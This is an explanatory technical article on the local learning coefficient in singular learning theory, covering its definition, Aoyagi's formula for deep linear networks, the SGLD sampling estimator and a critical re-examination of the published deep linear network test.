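# The SGLD estimator of the local learning coefficient and its test on deep linear networks

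## What the local learning coefficient measures, and where its exact value is known

The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes the shape of a statistical model's loss around one of its minima. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings produce the same predictions, such as neural networks. Near a minimum of a network's loss, the parameters can usually move in some directions while the loss hardly changes, and the LLC measures how much room those directions leave. A low value means that a large share of the nearby parameter settings do almost as well as the minimum. Researchers use the LLC to measure how complex a trained network is. Counting parameters works badly for this, because engineers can often remove most of a network's weights with little drop in performance.

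The main paper on estimating the LLC in large networks changed a great deal between versions. The preprint, now listed as *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), first appeared on 23 August 2023 as "Quantifying degeneracy in singular models via the learning coefficient", by Edmund Lau, Daniel Murfet and Susan Wei. That version proposed an estimator based on noisy gradient sampling, but it compared estimates with known values only in toy models with two parameters. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, judged this too little to show that the estimator was accurate for large neural networks. In February 2024 they tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which are neural networks without activation functions and do not appear in the 2023 version. The networks they tested had up to 100 million parameters. The revision of 30 September 2024 included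 this work, added Zach Furman and George Wang as authors and received its present title. It was published at AISTATS, a conference on statistics and machine learning, as *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2025).

### Regular and singular models

For each vector w of d parameters, a model defines a probability distribution p(y|x, w) over outputs y given inputs x. Its population loss L(w) is the average of −log p(y|x, w) over the true distribution of the data. For regression with Gaussian noise, this is the mean squared error, up to constants. In practice, L has to be estimated from a finite sample by the empirical loss L_n(w), which is the same average over n training examples. The LLC is a property of L. A parameter vector w∗ is a local minimum of L if no nearby vector has a lower loss.

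Classical statistics deals mostly with regular models. A model is regular if different parameters give different predictions and its Fisher information matrix is invertible everywhere. This matrix measures how strongly the predicted distribution changes when the parameters move a small step in each direction. A model that fails either condition is singular. In a regular model, the loss curves upwards in every direction from the best parameter.

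The two-parameter model y = w₂w₁x shows the difference. Only the product of the parameters matters, so (1, 6) and (2, 3) give the same function. If the true function is zero, the loss is proportional to w₁²w₂², and its minima form two crossing lines, w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0. Where the lines cross, the loss has no curvature in any direction. Degeneracy is the extent to which parameters near a minimum can change with little effect on the loss.

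### The volume law

Draw a small ball around w∗, small enough that no parameter in it has a lower loss or is a more degenerate minimum. Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters in the ball whose loss is within ε of L(w∗). As ε goes to zero, this volume follows the law

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

where c is a positive constant, λ = λ(w∗) is the local learning coefficient and m is a whole number, the multiplicity. In the simplest case m is 1 and the logarithm drops out. The exponent λ is always a rational number, though it need not be a whole or half number.

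Furman and Lau illustrate the law with two losses on the plane. For L = w₁² + w₂², the parameters with loss below ε fill a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1.

For L = w₁²w₂⁴ the low-loss region is a cross-shaped area around the two axes. In the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1, the loss at a given w₂ stays below ε as long as |w₁| is less than √ε/w₂². When |w₂| is smaller than ε^(1/4), this bound exceeds 1, so every w₁ in the square meets it. Integrating over w₂ gives a total area of 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). For small ε the term in ε^(1/4) dominates, so λ = 1/4. At ε = 0.0001 the cross covers 19 per cent of the square, compared with less than 0.01 per cent for the disc.

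For the product model, whose loss is w₁²w₂², the same calculation gives an area of 2√ε(−log ε) + 4√ε, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Both valleys widen at the same rate as ε grows, and the logarithm comes from the region where they meet.

In a regular model, λ is always d/2. Near its minimum, the loss is approximately a quadratic form given by the Hessian H (the matrix of second derivatives). The set of parameters with loss below ε is therefore an ellipsoid with d axes, each of length proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). Curvature affects only the constant of proportionality, which *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) gives as |det H|^(−1/2). Measures of flatness that rely on the Hessian fail in singular models because det H is zero at a degenerate minimum, which makes the constant infinite, and second derivatives no longer determine how the volume shrinks.

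The exponent λ can be interpreted as a number of bits. Specifying the low-loss region within a parameter space W takes −log₂(V(ε)/Vol(W)) bits. Halving ε multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), ignoring the logarithmic factor, so it takes λ more bits. Furman and Lau describe λ as the additional information needed to halve an error that is already small. This is half a bit per parameter for a regular model and a quarter of a bit in total for the loss w₁²w₂⁴.

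### Why a change of coordinates leaves it alone

A useful measure of complexity should not depend on how one writes down the parameters. A ReLU unit passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero, so multiplying the weights into it by a positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged. Laurent Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that such rescaling can change several popular measures of flatness.

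The LLC does not change, and the proof that Lau and colleagues give is short. Suppose a map φ takes one set of coordinates to another, that φ and its inverse are both smooth, and that corresponding points have the same loss. By the change-of-variables formula, the low-loss volume in the new coordinates is the integral of |det Dφ| over the low-loss region in the old ones, where Dφ is the matrix of first derivatives of φ. On a small closed ball this determinant lies between two positive constants c₁ and c₂. Hence

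c₁V(ε) ≤ Ṽ(ε) ≤ c₂V(ε)

where Ṽ is the volume in the new coordinates. Two functions that stay within constant factors of each other as ε goes to zero must have the same exponent λ and the same power of the logarithm. The argument needs the limit, because at any fixed ε the volume itself does depend on the coordinates.

### Local and global coefficients

The global learning coefficient, the older quantity in singular learning theory, is the smallest LLC among all global minima of the population loss. It depends on the model and the true distribution, whereas the LLC also depends on the particular solution, such as the one where a training run ended.

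The local and global learning coefficients can differ even with two parameters. Every point on either axis is a global minimum of the loss w₁²w₂⁴. Near (0, ½) the loss behaves like a multiple of w₁², so the LLC is 1/2. Near (½, 0) it behaves like a multiple of w₂⁴, so the LLC is 1/4. The LLC is also 1/4 at the origin, so the global coefficient is 1/4. This is half the LLC at every point on the line w₁ = 0 except the origin.

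### Why exact values are rare

The general method for computing λ exactly is resolution of singularities, which rests on a theorem Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. The theorem guarantees that new coordinates u exist, possibly in several overlapping patches, in which the excess loss L − L(w∗) is a product of powers, u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d), up to a positive factor. The volume factor of the coordinate change also becomes a product of powers, u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d), up to a positive factor. The coefficient λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all coordinates and patches. The multiplicity is the largest number of coordinates in one patch that attain this minimum.

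The loss w₁²w₂⁴ is already a product of powers, so it needs no change of variables. The candidate values are 1/2 and 1/4, and the coefficient is the smaller one, 1/4. The bowl w₁² + w₂² needs one substitution. Setting w₁ = u₁ and w₂ = u₁u₂ turns the loss into u₁²(1 + u₂²), with volume factor |u₁|. The coefficient is therefore (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which agrees with the area of the disc.

The theorem guarantees that suitable coordinates exist even for models with thousands or millions of parameters, but Hitchcock and Hoogland call the problem of finding them intractable in general. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, names two obstacles. The standard shortcut of calculating the coefficient from the exponents of the loss function's terms tends to fail for learning models, and the singular points of their loss functions are not isolated. Algebraic geometers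 have studied the same invariant, which they call the log canonical threshold, but mainly over the complex numbers, where its values can differ from the real-number values used in statistics.

Mathematicians have nonetheless worked out the value for some models, including restricted Boltzmann machines, naive Bayesian networks and several tree-shaped models with hidden variables. The important result for multilayer neural networks is Miki Aoyagi's from 2024, which covers deep linear networks of any depth and width. Her 2025 paper extends the analysis to three-layer networks with ReLU units.

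### Aoyagi's formula for deep linear networks

A deep linear network (DLN) multiplies its input by N weight matrices and outputs W_N ⋯ W₂W₁x. The input has width H₀, the output has width H_N, and the layers between have widths H₁ to H_(N−1). A DLN can only compute linear functions, which a single matrix could also compute. Its loss surface is much more complicated than that of a single matrix, because inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between adjacent layers leaves the output unchanged. If the true function is a linear map x ↦ Bx that the network can represent, the global learning coefficient depends only on the widths and the rank r of B.

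To compute it:

1. Subtract the rank from every width: Δ_i = H_i − r, for i from 0 to N.
2. Find the set Σ of ℓ + 1 layers, with sum S of their Δ values, that meets three conditions. Every Δ in Σ is smaller than every Δ outside it. S is at least ℓ times the largest Δ in Σ. S is less than ℓ times the smallest Δ outside Σ, if any layer is outside.
3. Set a = S − ℓ(⌈S/ℓ⌉ − 1), where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number.

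The coefficient and its multiplicity are

λ = [r(H₀ + H_N) − r²]/2 + a(ℓ − a)/(4ℓ) + S²/(4ℓ) − ¼ Σ Δ_σ²

m = a(ℓ − a) + 1

where the last sum in λ runs over the layers σ in the set Σ. Lau and colleagues print an algebraically equivalent expression, but they leave a undefined and write H_L for the output width. Hitchcock and Hoogland restate the theorem with both filled in. The formula is for networks without bias terms; Aoyagi shows that biases add half the output width to λ.

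The set Σ contains the narrow layers. A layer too wide to be in Σ does not affect λ, unless it is the input or output layer, whose width appears in the term in r.

Take the smallest interesting case, two weight matrices with widths 2, 2 and 2. The network has d = 8 parameters, and a regular model of that size would have λ = 4. All three Δ values are equal, so Σ must contain all three layers, and ℓ = 2. If the true matrix has rank 1, each Δ is 1 and S = 3. Rounding 3/2 up gives 2, so a = 3 − 2 = 1. The four terms of λ are then 3/2, 1/8, 9/8 and −3/4, which add up to 2. The other ranks work the same way:

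| Rank r of the true matrix | Each Δ | S | a | λ | m | d/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of the Fibers of the Multiplication Map*, found a much simpler description of what the formula computes. For a deep linear network, λ is half the codimension of the set of exact solutions, where the codimension is the dimension of the parameter space minus the dimension of that set. When the true matrix B has rank 2, W₂W₁ = B gives four independent equations in eight unknowns, so the codimension is 4 and λ is 2.

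At rank 0, the pairs of matrices with W₂W₁ = 0 form three families. In the first W₁ is zero, in the second W₂ is zero, and each of these has codimension 4. In the third, both matrices have determinant zero and W₂ sends every output of W₁ to zero. This family has codimension 3, which gives Aoyagi's value of 1.5. But a solution with W₁ = 0 and an invertible W₂ lies only in the first family. Near it the loss grows like the sum of the squares of the four entries of W₁, so its LLC is 2. Even in this tiny network, Aoyagi's value is exact for some perfect solutions and too low for others, which matters for anyone who uses it to check estimates at a randomly chosen solution.

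The simplification also shows a limit of deep linear networks as a model of degeneracy. For a general loss, half the codimension of the solution set is only an upper bound on λ. The solution set of the loss w₁²w₂⁴ has codimension 1, so the bound is 1/2, but λ is 1/4 because the loss rises so slowly away from the line w₂ = 0. The global coefficient of a deep linear network always equals the bound, which is why Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi call these networks "mildly singular".

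### What happens with depth

Lau and colleagues used the formula to ask whether deeper networks are more degenerate. They randomly chose architectures with 2 to 800 hidden layers and widths of 100 to 2,000, and a rank for the true matrix between zero and the narrowest width. The coefficient tended to fall as the number of layers grew, even though the number of parameters rose.

Depth is probably not the only reason. Drawing more widths tends to make the smallest one smaller, and in this design the smallest width also caps the rank. A smaller minimum width and a lower rank both reduce λ. The effect of depth is clearer when width and rank are held fixed, as in the case Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi work out, where all layers have the same width and the true matrix is zero. At width 100, their formula gives λ = 5,000 for one weight matrix, 3,750 for two, 2,750 for ten, and 2,525 for 100 or more.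 Going from one matrix to 100 raises d/2 from 5,000 to 500,000. At fixed width, then, extra depth lowers λ by a factor of about two at most, and nearly all the parameters it adds leave λ unchanged.

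## How the coefficient is estimated by sampling near a minimum

The volume V(ε) can't be measured directly in a large network. Even in a regular model with 100 parameters, halving ε divides the volume by 2^50, so points drawn at random around w∗ would almost never land in the low-loss region. *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Murfet and Wei, 2023) proposed drawing parameters from a distribution that favours low loss and estimating λ from how far their average loss lies above the minimum.

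### From volume to free energy

Bayesian statistics weighs a neighbourhood B of w∗ by its evidence, the integral

Z_n(B) = ∫_B exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw

where φ is the prior density. The local free energy is F_n(B) = −log Z_n(B). The lower it is, the more of the posterior probability lies in B.

The volume law determines how the free energy grows with the number of training examples n. Suppose for a moment that the population loss takes the place of L_n, that the prior is constant and that the multiplicity m is 1. Parameters whose loss exceeds the minimum by ε get a weight proportional to e^(−nε). Adding up these weights over a volume that grows like ε^λ gives a total proportional to n^(−λ), and minus the logarithm of that is λ log n plus a constant. Watanabe's theorem on the free energy gives the same leading terms for the empirical loss:

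F_n(B) = nL_n(w∗) + λ(w∗) log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_p(1)

The last term is a random remainder that stays bounded as n grows. In a regular model λ is d/2, so the first two terms are the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard score for choosing between models.

Subtracting nL_n(w∗) from the free energy and dividing by log n gives λ, up to the smaller terms. But computing the free energy requires integrating over a region with as many dimensions as the network has parameters.

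### An average loss in place of the free energy

The estimator makes two substitutions. A Gaussian pull towards w∗ replaces the hard edge of the neighbourhood, and an average loss replaces the free energy. The average runs over parameters drawn from the density proportional to

exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w∗‖²)

The localization strength γ sets how strongly parameters are pulled toward w∗. The inverse temperature β scales the influence of the data. At β = 1 the sampled distribution is an ordinary posterior with a Gaussian prior centred on w∗, and a smaller β flattens it into a tempered posterior.

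Watanabe proved in 2013 that one particular temperature, β = 1/log n, makes the average of nL_n agree with the free energy in its two leading terms. He called this average the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC). Putting a localized WBIC in place of the free energy gives the estimator:

λ̂(w∗) = nβ (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w∗)), with β = 1/log n

Furman and Lau print the factor in front as 1/β, but β is meant.

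The formula works because, under the volume law with m = 1, the excess loss of a sampled parameter follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ). Multiplying this mean by nβ gives λ for any β. A particular β is needed because the training data are a random sample. In a regular model that contains the true distribution, the total loss nL_n is about d/2 lower at the parameters that best fit the training data than at w∗. At β = 1, the sampled parameters have an average total loss d/2 above the best fit, which is about the same as the loss at w∗, so the estimate is near zero. At β = 1/log n, their average total loss is (d/2) log n above the best fit, and the error falls to 1/log n of the true value, which is still 14 per cent at n = 1,000 and 9 per cent at n = 100,000.

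In practice w∗ is unknown, so the estimator uses the parameters where training ended instead. Lau and colleagues also mention a variant that needs no baseline loss. It compares the average losses at two temperatures, which requires running more chains.

### The sampler, line by line

Traditional samplers compute the loss on the whole training set at every step, which is too slow for large datasets. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011, uses a small random batch of examples instead. If L_B is the average loss on a minibatch B and η is the step size, each update is

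w ← w + (η/2)[−nβ∇L_B(w) + γ(w∗ − w)] + N(0, η)

The gradient term moves w towards lower loss and the γ term moves it back towards w∗. The last term adds independent Gaussian noise of variance η to every parameter. Without it, this would be ordinary gradient descent with a penalty on distance. The full procedure is:

1. Set w to w∗ and start an empty list of losses.
2. Choose a random minibatch B from the training data.
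3. Compute L_B(w) and add it to the list.
4. Compute the gradient on the same minibatch, draw the noise and update w.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the chain has T steps.
6. Average the listed losses and multiply by n. This is the estimate of the WBIC.
7. Compute nL_n(w∗) on the full training set, subtract it and divide by log n.

Reusing the minibatch in step 3 takes almost no extra computation, because computing the gradient already produces this loss. The minibatch loss is an unbiased estimate of L_n(w), since the choice of B does not depend on w, but it is noisy. If the losses of individual examples have a standard deviation of 1, their average over 1,000 steps with minibatches of 500 has a standard error of about 0.0014. The estimator multiplies this by nβ, which is 8,686 for n = 100,000, so the error in λ̂ is about 12. That is small for a network with an LLC in the thousands but too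 large for a model with two parameters. For their synthetic tests in 2023, Lau and colleagues used the full training set at every step.

### A quadratic loss in one dimension

For the loss L_n(w) = (h/2)(w − w∗)², where h is the curvature, one can calculate the estimate exactly. The sampling density is a Gaussian with variance 1/(nβh + γ), so the average loss is h/(2(nβh + γ)) and

λ̂ = ½ · nβh/(nβh + γ)

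The true LLC is 1/2 for every positive h, however small, and 0 for h = 0. With n = 100,000 the estimates are:

| Curvature h | True LLC | Estimate with γ = 1 | Estimate with γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.004 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The estimator gives a direction its full value of one half only if its curvature is well above γ/(nβ), which is about 0.0001 for γ = 1 and 0.01 for γ = 100. Below that threshold, the Gaussian pull rather than the loss limits how far w can move, so the direction looks flat. In a quadratic loss with many dimensions, the contributions add up, so λ̂ is a soft count of the directions whose curvature exceeds the threshold, at one half each. More data lowers the threshold, and for any fixed γ the estimate in this example tends to the true value as n grows.

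The example also shows that the estimate, unlike the LLC, depends on the units of w. Measuring w in units a hundred times smaller changes h from 1 to 0.0001. The LLC stays at 1/2, but with γ = 1 the estimate falls from 0.50 to 0.23. Furman and Lau tested the estimator under such changes by rescaling two adjacent layers of a small ReLU network over eight orders of magnitude. The estimates stayed constant up to sampling error, but they had set a separate step size for each layer by hand to offset the rescaling.

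A very small γ can let the chain drift too far from w∗, because in a flat direction the Gaussian pull lets w spread over a distance of about 1/√γ. For γ = 0.0001, this distance is 100. In the two-parameter models of 2023, chains with this setting drifted far from w∗, where they could reach regions with a different loss and a different LLC. With γ = 10,000, the pull outweighed the loss.

### Tuning and failure

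Lau and colleagues found that the step size was the most important setting. The quadratic example shows why, ignoring minibatch noise. With a = nβh + γ, each update multiplies the distance from w∗ by 1 − ηa/2 and adds noise of variance η. The chain settles at an average loss 1/(1 − ηa/4) times the correct one. At ηa = 2 the estimate is twice the correct value, and at ηa = 4 or above the chain diverges. The steepest direction therefore limits the step size for the whole network.

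Shallow directions need long chains because the chain starts at w∗, where the loss is lowest, and takes on the order of 1/(ηa) steps to spread out to its final width. For their smaller deep linear networks, Lau and colleagues used n = 100,000, γ = 1, a step size of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 10,000 steps. At these settings, the chain needs a few hundred steps to spread out along a direction with curvature 1, but would need about a million along one with curvature 0.0001. After 10,000 steps, the estimate for the shallower direction would be about 0.002 instead of 0.23.

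The 2024 revision therefore advises lengthening the chain until the loss stops rising and discarding the earlier samples, called the burn-in. If the loss is still rising, even slowly, the estimate can be far too low. In its experiments on deep linear networks and image classifiers, the revision kept only the last tenth of each chain. The 2023 version averaged over the whole chain, and in its test on an image classifier with 1.9 million parameters, the estimates kept rising as the chain grew from 100 to 1,000 steps.

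To check the step size, the revision borrows a quantity from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA). MALA proposes the same kind of noisy gradient step but computes the gradient on all the data, and then accepts or rejects the step so as to cancel the numerical error. The probability of accepting a move from w to w′ is

min(1, π(w′)q(w|w′) / (π(w)q(w′|w)))

where π is the target density and q(w′|w) is the probability density of proposing w′ from w. SGLD keeps every step, so here the number serves only as a warning light, and computing it at one step in twenty is enough. Lau and colleagues recommend an average between 0.9 and 0.95.

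In their appendix, they then recommend increasing the step size when acceptance falls below this range and considering a decrease when acceptance is above it. This advice appears to be reversed. They also explain there that low acceptance indicates large numerical error and that too large a step causes such error, so low acceptance calls for a smaller step. The printed formula for log π also lacks a minus sign in front of the loss.

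Some failures are obvious without a diagnostic. If the step size is too large and the chain enters a region of high loss, the steep gradient there can send it somewhere steeper still, until the numbers overflow. A negative estimate means the sampled parameters had a lower average loss than w∗. Either w∗ was not a minimum, as can happen when training stops early, or the chain drifted to a region of lower loss. A shorter chain, a smaller step or a larger γ can prevent the drift, but each also makes the sampler explore less, which lowers the estimate. For such cases, the revision suggests keeping γ between 1 and 10, and lowering the step size while lengthening the chain.

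### Early checks

In the 2023 version, Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on models of the form y = w₁^(k₁) w₂^(k₂) x plus noise, where the true function is zero and the exact LLC at the origin follows from the exponents. Each test used 1,000 data points, γ = 1 and 10,000 SGLD steps, and they repeated it ten times with new data. For comparison, they ran the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), which is slower and more rigorous. The table gives means, with standard deviations in brackets.

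| Product in the model | True LLC | m | SGLD | NUTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁w₂³ | 0.17 | 1 | 0.11 (0.07) | 0.12 (0.04) |
| w₁w₂² | 0.25 | 1 | 0.14 (0.12) | 0.19 (0.11) |
| w₂ | 0.50 | 1 | 0.45 (0.11) | 0.41 (0.12) |
| w₁ | 0.50 | 1 | 0.47 (0.13) | 0.43 (0.12) |
| w₁w₂ | 0.50 | 2 | 0.32 (0.14) | 0.33 (0.15) |

Every average is too low for both NUTS and SGLD, so the sampler is probably not the main cause. In the models with a single active parameter, the 14 per cent error expected at n = 1,000 would lower the estimate from 0.50 to 0.43, close to what both samplers found. For w₁w₂, the logarithm in the volume law lowers the estimate further, because the estimator does not correct for the multiplicity m. To leading order, this reduction is (m − 1)/log(nβ), which is 0.20 at n = 1,000 and still 0.11 at n = 100,000.

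The 2023 version claimed only that the estimates rank minima correctly on average. A further test with a loss proportional to (w₁ − 1)²(w₁² + w₂²)⁴ supported this. Its minima are the line w₁ = 1, where the LLC is 1/2, and the origin, where it is 1/4. Over 500 repeats, the estimates at the origin were lower on average than those at a point on the line, and both clustered around their true values. Single runs are less reliable. In the table, the standard deviation for w₁w₂² is nearly as large as the estimate.

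None of these tests used minibatches. In February 2024, Furman and Lau compared SGLD, using minibatches of 32, with MALA in a ReLU network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of 20 units and ten outputs. They varied the dataset from 100 to 100,000 examples. The two methods produced nearly the same estimates at every dataset size, and SGLD required far less computation on the large datasets. The revision includes the same comparison.

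This is good evidence that minibatches do little harm in a small network under favourable conditions. The network itself had generated the labels without noise, so the loss at w∗ was zero on every minibatch and the sampling error described above almost vanished. Agreement with MALA does not establish that either estimate was right, because nobody knows the exact LLC of this network. Both samplers used a step size of 10⁻⁵, and if their chains were too short to explore the shallow directions, both estimates would have been too low.

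### What is proved and what is open

Watanabe's theorems on the free energy expansion and the WBIC require technical conditions, including that the parameters lie in a closed and bounded region. With exact samples from the tempered posterior on a small closed ball around w∗, the estimator would be asymptotically unbiased, meaning its average error would vanish as n grows. The practical method differs from this setting in two ways.

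The Gaussian pull does not restrict sampling to a bounded region, so the theorem for bounded regions does not apply. Lau and colleagues leave open which values of γ make the localized quantity equal the LLC. A fixed γ cannot work in every case. For example, the loss w₁²w₂⁴ has an LLC of 1/2 at the point (0, ½), but the Gaussian also gives some weight to the more degenerate line w₂ = 0. As n grows, that line dominates the average, and the ideal estimate tends to 1/4. Letting γ grow with n would suppress the line's contribution, but the quadratic example shows that γ must grow more slowly than nβ, or it will hide real curvature.

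The sampler is also a departure, because SGLD replaces full gradients with minibatch gradients and so loses the formal guarantee of unbiased sampling, as Furman and Lau acknowledge. Mathematicians have proved that SGLD converges to the right distribution under certain conditions, but Hitchcock and Hoogland show that deep linear networks don't meet the standard ones. Those conditions require the gradient of the log-posterior to grow at most in proportion to the distance travelled, or limit its growth in a similar way. With N layers, the empirical loss is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights, so its gradient has degree 2N − 1. The conditions therefore hold only for N = 1, when the network is a single matrix and has no degenerate minima.

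Hitchcock and Hoogland also cite a negative result. A 2011 theorem by Martin Hutzenthaler and colleagues shows that the full-gradient version of the algorithm diverges whenever the gradient grows faster than linearly. Hitchcock and Hoogland call the fact that SGLD still yields useful local estimates "an open theoretical problem". A convergence proof for bounded parameter spaces would not solve it, because the experiments do not confine the chain to a bounded region. They regard what determines the region a chain explores in practice as a central question.

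The sampler probably stays near w∗ partly because the chain is short. At the settings for the smaller deep linear networks, 10,000 steps of noise move a parameter in a flat direction by about 0.07, while the Gaussian pull with γ = 1 would let it spread to about 1. In those runs, the short chain did more than the Gaussian pull to keep the sampler near w∗.

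## The deep linear network test and its re-examination

The deep linear network test compares SGLD estimates with the values from Aoyagi's formula. The 2024 revision of *The Local Learning Coefficient* reports the test with the same settings that Furman and Lau used.

### The design

For each experiment, Furman and Lau drew the number of weight matrices and the width of every layer at random, from ranges that depended on the size class. They then filled the matrices with Gaussian random numbers of variance 1. To make the solutions more realistic, they reduced some matrices to a random rank, with probability one half. Their description doesn't make clear whether this probability applied to each matrix or to the whole network.

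The resulting parameters w∗ defined the true function, so w∗ was a global minimum by construction. Each input coordinate was uniform between −10 and 10, and the labels were the network's own outputs, with no noise added. SGLD then ran from w∗ with γ = 1 and minibatches of 500, and only the last tenth of each chain counted. Furman and Lau tuned the step size and chain length once for each class:

| Size class (parameters) | Weight matrices | Widths | n | Step size η | SGLD steps | Experiments |
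|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 100,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 100,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 1,000,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 1,000,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 1,000,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 93 |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 1,000,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 54 |

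The class names are approximate, since the ranges for the largest class allow anything from 500,000 to 360 million parameters, with an average of about 64 million. Lau and colleagues explain that computing resources limited the number of experiments and that some failed because the SGLD chain diverged. They do not say how many failed in each class. If networks with steep losses failed more often, the remaining networks are an easier sample for the estimator.

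The published recipe also seems to omit a step. With three matrices of width 500 and weights of variance 1, the largest curvature of the loss would exceed 100,000, even if the squared error is averaged over the outputs. A step size of 2 × 10⁻⁸ is stable only up to a curvature of about 2,800. The chains in that class evidently ran, so the weights were probably scaled down, and anyone repeating the test would need to know how.

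### Results

The main plot shows the estimate against Aoyagi's value for every network, on logarithmic axes, with a dashed line where the two are equal. Lau and colleagues conclude from it that the estimator is accurate up to 100 million parameters. Further plots show each size class on a linear scale and the distribution of the relative error, (λ − λ̂)/λ. Neither paper gives an average error in its text, so readers have to judge the accuracy from the plots.

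Logarithmic axes make errors look small, since an error of 20 per cent moves a point by only 8 per cent of the distance between 10 and 100. The wide range of network sizes also makes the agreement look closer. When all layers have width H, the global coefficient lies between H²/4 and H²/2 for any depth and rank, so an estimate based only on width could come within a factor of two. The test does rule out that the estimator merely counts parameters. For ten 100 × 100 matrices, half the number of parameters, d/2, is 50,000, which is at least ten times the coefficient.

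A second version of the test started from a minimum found by training, as a user would have to. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum ran for 50,000 steps, and the estimator used the final parameters. Lau and colleagues had worried about using the same data both to find the minimum and to estimate the LLC there, but they saw no loss of accuracy.

To check the step size, they also plotted the average MALA acceptance probability for every chain. It varied widely within the classes, with a tail of low values. They attribute this to tuning only once per class, since local geometry differs even between networks of similar size. They warn that estimates with low acceptance may be poor.

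### What the noiseless labels make easier

As in the comparison with MALA, noiseless labels remove most of the sampling noise. They also remove the error from fitting a noisy sample, which in a regular model would still be about 7 per cent at n = 1,000,000.

The same feature weakens the test at trained minima. If the training inputs span the input space, any parameters that fit all the noiseless training examples also have zero population loss. SGD could therefore stop too early but not overfit, so the result provides little evidence about the harm from using noisy data twice.

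In the three largest classes, the average network has more parameters than there are training examples, which in an ordinary neural network could make the empirical loss very different from the population loss. But the loss of a deep linear network depends only on the product of its matrices, and a million examples determine a product with at most 3,000 inputs very well. By a standard result on random matrices, the empirical loss stays within about 12 per cent of the population loss everywhere in parameter space. The two losses therefore have the same LLC, and sampling with the empirical loss was almost as good as sampling with the population loss.

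### The reference value is only a lower bound

Aoyagi's formula gives the global coefficient, but Furman and Lau ran the estimator at one randomly chosen solution, where the LLC may be higher. Lau and colleagues pointed out this distinction. They did not expect the LLC to vary much between the global minima of a deep linear network, but said they were not certain.

If no matrix has reduced rank, the two values agree. The product of random full-rank matrices has rank r equal to the smallest width. The network cannot produce a higher rank, and the rank cannot fall close to w∗, so the product stays within the set of matrices of rank r there. That set has dimension r(H₀ + H_N − r), and small changes to the weights can move the product in every direction within it. The loss therefore behaves like a sum of that many squares, and the LLC is half the dimension. Aoyagi's formula gives the same value,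 because its other terms vanish when r equals the smallest width. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi prove the corresponding geometric fact, that the set of solutions is smooth in this case.

The LLC can therefore differ from the global coefficient only after a rank cut, as in the network with two 2 × 2 matrices and a true product of zero. Its global coefficient is 1.5, but the LLC is 2 wherever one matrix is zero and the other is invertible.

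The value 1.5 belongs to solutions such as W₁ = diag(1, 0) and W₂ = diag(0, 1). If small changes turn W₁ into rows (1 + a, b) and (c, d), and W₂ into rows (p, q) and (s, 1 + t), the product becomes

(1 + a)p + qc, bp + qd

(1 + a)s + (1 + t)c, bs + (1 + t)d

To first order, these entries are p, 0, s + c and d. The second entry, bp + qd, is always much smaller than p and d together, so it adds no independent condition. The loss therefore behaves like a sum of three squares, so the LLC is 3/2.

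Random rank cuts rarely produce a solution like this one. Two random matrices of rank 1 almost never multiply to zero, so a zero product almost always means that one matrix is zero. If the coin toss applies to each matrix separately, the other matrix is invertible in 8 out of 11 draws with a zero product. The LLC is then 2, and an exact estimator would appear to be 33 per cent too high. In the remaining draws the other matrix has rank 1 or 0, and the LLC is 1.5.

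The gap can be larger in deeper networks. Take ten matrices of width 100, cut one to rank r and leave the others invertible. Changing the cut matrix alone can move the product in all 10,000 directions, so the LLC is 5,000 whatever r is. The formula of Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi gives the global coefficient:

| Rank r of the cut matrix | LLC at this solution | Global coefficient | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
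| 0 | 5,000 | 2,750 | 45% |
| 10 | 5,000 | 3,177.5 | 36% |
| 50 | 5,000 | 4,437.5 | 11% |
| 90 | 5,000 | 4,977.5 | 0.5% |

This is the largest possible gap for these widths and ranks, because a product with 10,000 entries cannot impose more than 10,000 conditions. Cutting several matrices can narrow the gap, as in the 2 × 2 example, and wider hidden layers can close it. For example, with two inputs, three hidden units and two outputs, the solutions with product zero form two families, both of codimension 4, so the global coefficient is 2.

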